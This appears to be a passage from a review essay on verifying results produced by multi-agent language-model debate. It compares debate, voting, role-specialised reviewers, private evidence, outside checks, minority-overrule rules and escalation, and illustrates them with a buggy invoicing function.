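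$$0.36 \times \tfrac{7}{9} + 0.48 \times \tfrac{5}{8} + 0.16 \times \tfrac{3}{7} \approx 0.65$$

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks, calculated from the scores that Zhu and colleagues report.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote before any debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied first answers, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
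| Trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied first answers and trained confidence | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Ordinary debate did worse than the vote, but debate with both additions did about two points better. The comparison is biased towards debate because the vote used only five answers from an untrained model. With Llama, training without confidence scores produced more than half of the gain. Across 26,624 cases, the number of different first answers by itself barely predicted the gain from debate, with correlations of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

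An acceptance step has only two possible verdicts, so getting varied first answers would mean asking ten reviewers and making sure any objection enters the debate. This would not catch a bug that all ten overlook. Confidence may also be least reliable in the agents that do the checking. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) paired an agent that constructs an answer with one that audits it, and measured confidence by the probabilities each model assigned to its own words. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this measure scored 0.804 at detecting serious reasoning failures for the constructing agent but only 0.634 for the auditor.

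### Five roles and a demand for positive evidence

The strongest case for debate without outside evidence is AEGIS-D, a system that checks answers to competition mathematics problems. In *When Wrong Answers Look Right*, Sun, Xu and colleagues had five agents analyse a proposed answer separately and then exchange arguments for up to five rounds. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the same experiment in more detail, since the figures match and the two papers share some authors.

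All five agents ran on GPT-5.2 but had different instructions. One checked the algebra, one checked whether the theorems applied, one solved the problem from scratch, one looked at boundary cases, and one cross-checked the result numerically or symbolically. In every round, each agent had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new check.

An agent could record that the evidence supported the answer, that the evidence refuted it, or that the agent's own reasoning was insufficient to decide. The system accepted an answer only if at least three agents recorded support, so an agent that only failed to find a mistake did not count towards acceptance. Under this rule, a reviewer who approved the invoicing function because nothing looked wrong would not have helped it pass.

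The test used 195 proposed answers to 58 problems, of which 58 were right and 137 wrong. The table gives averages over three runs.

| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Right answers rejected (of 58) | 27.7 | 21.0 |
| Accepted answers that were right (precision) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with every answer classified correctly (of 58) | 19.3 | 34.7 |
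| Model calls per answer | 1 | up to 25 |

By these counts, debate led to acceptance about 29 times as often for right answers as for wrong ones, compared with 2.9 times for the single judge. Acceptance after debate was far stronger evidence that an answer was right than unanimity was in either Kohli's or Shu's panel, and it came from copies of one model.

It is less clear how much of the improvement came from debating. Sun and colleagues found that, after they accounted for repeated checking, most of the remaining drop in wrong acceptances came from the different roles and the demand for positive evidence. Neither requires agents to read one another's work, so five specialists who never debated might do nearly as well. The single judge was also a weak baseline, since it had one call at a low reasoning setting.

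Even with debate, the system rejected 21 of the 58 correct answers (36%). Some solutions were too hard for the agents to check, and the agents raised mathematically wrong objections to others. Someone filtering a large pool of training data can tolerate this rejection rate because they can discard good items. But a multi-agent system that needs every step would send more than a third of its correct work back to the agent that produced it or on to a more intensive check.

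### Giving each agent different evidence

Roles and confidence scores give a panel no new facts, and Dietrich and List showed that jurors who share the same evidence cannot do better than that evidence allows. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do better when each has some evidence the others lack. They used 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents collected before the outcome was known. Their system, InfoDelphi, gives the most relevant half of the documents to all three agents and divides the rest among them. The agents make forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again.

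| Set-up | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| InfoDelphi | 77.9 |
| InfoDelphi with a third round | 75.7 |
| All documents given to every agent | 75.7 |
| Private documents, no exchange | 74.1 |
| Standard debate | 73.9 |
| Private documents, forecasts exchanged without reasons | 70.4 |

Sharing reasons clearly mattered, because agents that saw only one another's forecasts did worse than agents that saw nothing from the others. Presumably they moved towards a number without learning the fact behind it. The evidence for dividing the documents among the agents is weaker. InfoDelphi beat the version with shared documents by 2.2 points, or eight questions, but the lead falls to one point if InfoDelphi's average over three runs, 76.7%, is used instead.

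Li and colleagues also give a formula in which making half of the evidence private cuts the correlation between agents' errors from 1 to 0.5. The formula assumes that errors about different private documents are unrelated, but the agents were all copies of gpt-5.4-mini and may misread different documents in the same way. Dividing the documents also gives the panel no more information than one agent could get by reading all thirty.

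Giving agents different information creates a new risk that an agent may never mention a fact only it has. Psychologists have studied this "hidden profile" problem in human groups since the 1980s. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks in which agents share some information and each also has a private clue. They can identify the right decision only by combining what they know. *Consilience* (2026) summarises the results for 15 models. Groups often agreed on a wrong answer even though they had enough information between them. Neither larger models nor better reasoners were reliably better at pooling what they knew.

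Suppose only C receives the page of the invoicing specification that says to count both the first and last day. If C comments on how the code handles public holidays instead, A and B cannot discover the bug. A system can reduce this risk by requiring every agent to copy the relevant passages from its private material into a shared record before giving a verdict.

### What can outside checks miss?

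A test run or a formal proof can show that every agent in a debate is wrong. Ding and colleagues argue that automated discoveries are trustworthy when they are accepted on the basis of such checks rather than the model's own judgement. One of their examples is FunSearch, which produced new mathematical results by running and scoring programs that a language model proposed. By contrast, the paper on ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones.

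Each kind of check has gaps of its own, and the bug in the invoicing function could get through any of them.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss | How the bug could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test run | The output matches the expected value on the inputs tried | Other inputs, wrong expected values | The sample period ends on a Sunday, so leaving out the last day changes nothing |
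| Retrieved source | A document supports the claim | Errors in the document, an outdated version, a misreading | The reviewer finds an old specification that left out the last day |
| Formal proof | The code meets a precisely stated condition on every input | A condition that differs from what people wanted | The condition itself leaves out the last day |

Cheng and colleagues provide figures on what test runs miss. They had a language model turn competition problems into programs that generate new problems and compute the answers. When a program kept the original calculation and had to reproduce the known answer, experts accepted all 220 problems they audited. When the model changed the calculation to make the problem harder, the program had no known answer to reproduce. These programs ran correctly and a model judge had checked their answers, yet experts accepted only 1,733 of 2,299 problems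 (75.4%) at the first audit. Some programs mishandled boundary cases, as the invoicing function does, and some questions allowed two readings when the program computed the answer to only one. The difference suggests that a test run is most useful when somebody already knows the correct result.

A record of where a document or measurement came from helps but does not make it true. He and Yu require a digital signature on every reading from a monitoring device. The signature proves which device sent the reading and that nobody altered it, but misleading readings from a badly configured device also carry valid signatures. Physical experiments have the same weakness. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that made dozens of inorganic compounds. Later scrutiny of how it identified them showed that its success depended on trustworthy measurement.

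A formal proof leaves the fewest gaps, because a proof assistant such as Lean checks every step mechanically and the result covers all inputs. But someone still has to translate the requirement into formal language, and many intermediate results, such as a literature summary or a program design, have no precise statement to prove.

A language model often writes the test, chooses the document or states the condition that serves as the outside check. If the model shares the author's mistake, the check will repeat it. A developer can lower this risk by having an instance that has not seen the code derive the expected values from the specification. Using values that no model produced lowers the risk further.

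### Why check the answers from round 0?

An outside check works best before the agents read one another's answers. In Shu's experiment, a test result that counted as one vote among seven never changed a decision after the first exchange. A system could avoid this by letting a failed test block acceptance regardless of the vote, but the timing would still matter.

Disagreement at round 0 shows where a resource-intensive check is worth running, but a single exchange removes most of that disagreement. Reviewers working alone also suggest different things to test. C would ask for a run on Monday to Friday, but nobody will ask for it if C has already dropped its objection. A test result available before the debate gives the agents a new fact to reason about, so an agent that changes its mind may not just be deferring to the majority.

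Checking only the sub-results that instances disagree on would miss the errors they share. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same wrong label on 29 items without any contact with each other. Checks that take little effort, such as test runs, should therefore cover every sub-result, and more demanding checks should be added where the instances disagree.

### When should a system overrule the majority or escalate?

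Some debates end without agreement. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) ran two rounds of debate among GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. The agents were still split two to one on 686 of them, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these (25.5%).

They trained a set of decision trees to find those cases, using 22 features of the debate records, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the lone agent introduced new arguments. The trees overruled the majority 48 times, were right 39 times (81.2%), and raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points. GPT-4o, which read the full debates, overruled the majority 164 times, was right 70 times (42.7%), and lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points.

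He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o still did better than overruling splits at random, which would have been right only 25.5% of the time. It also intervened more than three times as often as the trained rule, and might have been more accurate if it had intervened only in its clearest cases.

The trained rule missed 136 of the 175 questions on which the lone agent was right, and it needs debates with known answers to learn from. He and colleagues also set how cautious the rule should be on each benchmark using the same predictions they scored it on, which makes the result look better than it would be on new questions. With one setting for all benchmarks, the gain fell to 1.1 points. The rule did best in grade-school maths, where all 11 of its reversals were right, probably because a lone agent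 that is right there can point to a specific arithmetic error.

An acceptance step can hold a result back for another check instead of reversing the verdict. GPT-4o's judgement looks more useful for that purpose. Rechecking the 164 results that GPT-4o would have overturned would have covered 70 of the 175 wrong majorities, along with 94 right ones. The trained rule would have sent only 39 wrong majorities for a recheck.

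*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) considers when to stop a debate. After each round, a judge scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. Wald's sequential test then turns these scores into a decision to stop or continue. If the agents are clearly not converging, the system can pass the question to a stronger model or a person. The agents were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

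| | Maths: correct | Maths: calls | Exam questions: correct | Exam questions: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
| Stopping rule | 97.0% | 4.06 | 94.2% | 32 |

In grade-school maths, the rule nearly always stopped the debate after one round. On the exam questions from MMLU, it almost never stopped the debate before the limit of eight rounds, because the agents agreed just as closely when they were wrong. The judge's average score was 0.95 for debates that ended in a wrong answer and 0.93 for those that ended in a right one. A plain vote did as well as either form of debate and used less compute, though scores were so close to 100% that the experiment could not have detected a small benefit from debate.

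Morandi's calibration step may be more useful than the stopping rule. It compares the scores of right and wrong outcomes on questions with known answers. If the scores don't differ, agreement should not decide anything on that kind of task. Morandi used 40 questions per task, which is too few for models this accurate, because they would get only two or three wrong on MMLU and perhaps none in maths.

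### Counting sources instead of agents

The provenance-isolated epistemic quorum, He and Yu's control system for cloud infrastructure, counts how many separate sources support a claim, not how many agents agree with it.

Their main example is a database with three copies, one of which, the primary, handles all changes. The primary stops answering queries. If it has crashed, the system should promote another copy. But if it is still running normally behind a broken network link, promoting another copy would leave two primaries accepting conflicting changes. Ten agents that read the error message would all agree that the primary is unreachable, but they would all be relying on one observation. A management connection that bypasses the normal network can fail independently of the query, so it counts as another source.

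Language models may propose an explanation only as a chain of formal steps that starts from signed readings. An ordinary program checks the steps and counts the complete proofs that have no source in common. The system needs two such proofs to tolerate one faulty source. The proposed action must also be safe under every explanation that the evidence has not ruled out, which prevents a promotion while a broken link remains possible. If the evidence is insufficient, the system takes more readings or calls for help.

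In a first pilot with five models and 40 cases, strict checking let through no unsafe action, but it also blocked all 19 repairs the system should have made. It discarded 140 of the 284 proofs the models submitted and never requested another reading. He and Yu then allowed models to correct badly formed proofs and added a way to collect more readings. They report no unsafe approvals in later tests as long as the system's assumptions held. These tests included simulated faults, live runs with language models and a real database cluster. However, He and Yu labelled all the test cases themselves. Full enforcement of a real promotion and the isolation of hardware faults across several machines also remain open.

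The method also requires engineers to write down in advance how the infrastructure can fail and which actions are safe. As He and Yu accept, an ordinary program is faster and more reliable than a language model in small, fully specified settings. Few research claims or pieces of new software come with such specifications, but a simpler version of the idea still applies to them, which is to record the source of each piece of evidence and count each source only once.

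### A complete acceptance procedure

The invoicing function can illustrate how these additions might work together. The steps come from separate experiments, which did not test them in combination.

The system first collects blind verdicts. A, B and C each receive the code and the original specification, and none of them sees another's reply. Each has to choose a sample period, state the count it expects, and record whether the evidence supports the function, refutes it or is insufficient. A and B choose periods that end on a Sunday, for which the function returns the right count, and record that the evidence supports it. C chooses Monday to Friday, expects five and records that the code returns four.

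A program then runs the function on all three periods and on the company's fixed tests. The function passes on the two periods that end on a Sunday and fails on Monday to Friday. If every reviewer had recorded support and every test had passed, the system would have accepted the function at this point. The failed run proves that the function returns four for Monday to Friday, but C could still have misread the specification.

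The debate covers only that disagreement. Each instance receives the failed test, the sentence about which days to count, and an instruction to name the single point of agreement or disagreement that most affects correctness. Zhao and colleagues gave this instruction in their main experiments. Like the judge in an adversarial debate, the agents have only one step to check. The system rejects the function unless someone can show from the specification that five is the wrong count, so A and B cannot override the failed test by majority. One exchange is enough, because later rounds changed almost nothing in Shu's experiment.

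The system records what supports its decision: the sentence from the specification, the inputs and outputs of the test run, the three blind verdicts, and C's objection. Two reviewers who cite the same sentence count as one source, and approvals given after the exchange do not count as additional sources. Once the author repairs the function, fresh instances review it and the program repeats the tests. The new record then includes the result that Monday to Friday returns five, which answers the objection.

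If the exchange does not settle the matter, or if nothing outside the models' judgement supports the result, the system escalates the result. A stronger model with access to the full documents could review it first. If that model cannot cite evidence, a person could decide. Correct results that the panel cannot confirm also need this route, but AEGIS-D simply rejected them.

The procedure fails if all three reviewers leave out the last day, because the function would then return the counts they expect. Only an expected value from elsewhere, such as an invoice the accounts department had already checked, would expose the bug. A person should therefore also audit a random sample of the results that passed without dispute, so that the developer can see how often the panel is unanimously wrong.

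| Outcome for one sub-result | Model calls |
|---|---|
| All reviewers record support and all tests pass | 3 |
| One exchange settles a disagreement | 6 |
| A stronger model has to look as well | 7 |
| For comparison: three-agent consensus debate with two exchanges | 9 |
| For comparison: AEGIS-D | up to 25 |

Rejecting the faulty function takes six calls. The repair takes at least one more, and three fresh reviews bring the total to ten. If reviewers disagree on a fifth of a task's twenty sub-results, and a quarter of those disagreements go to a stronger model, the procedure needs about 73 calls, not counting repairs or human time. A consensus debate on every sub-result would need 180. If reviewers disagreed on 40%, close to the rate of split votes that He and colleagues found, the procedure would need 86.
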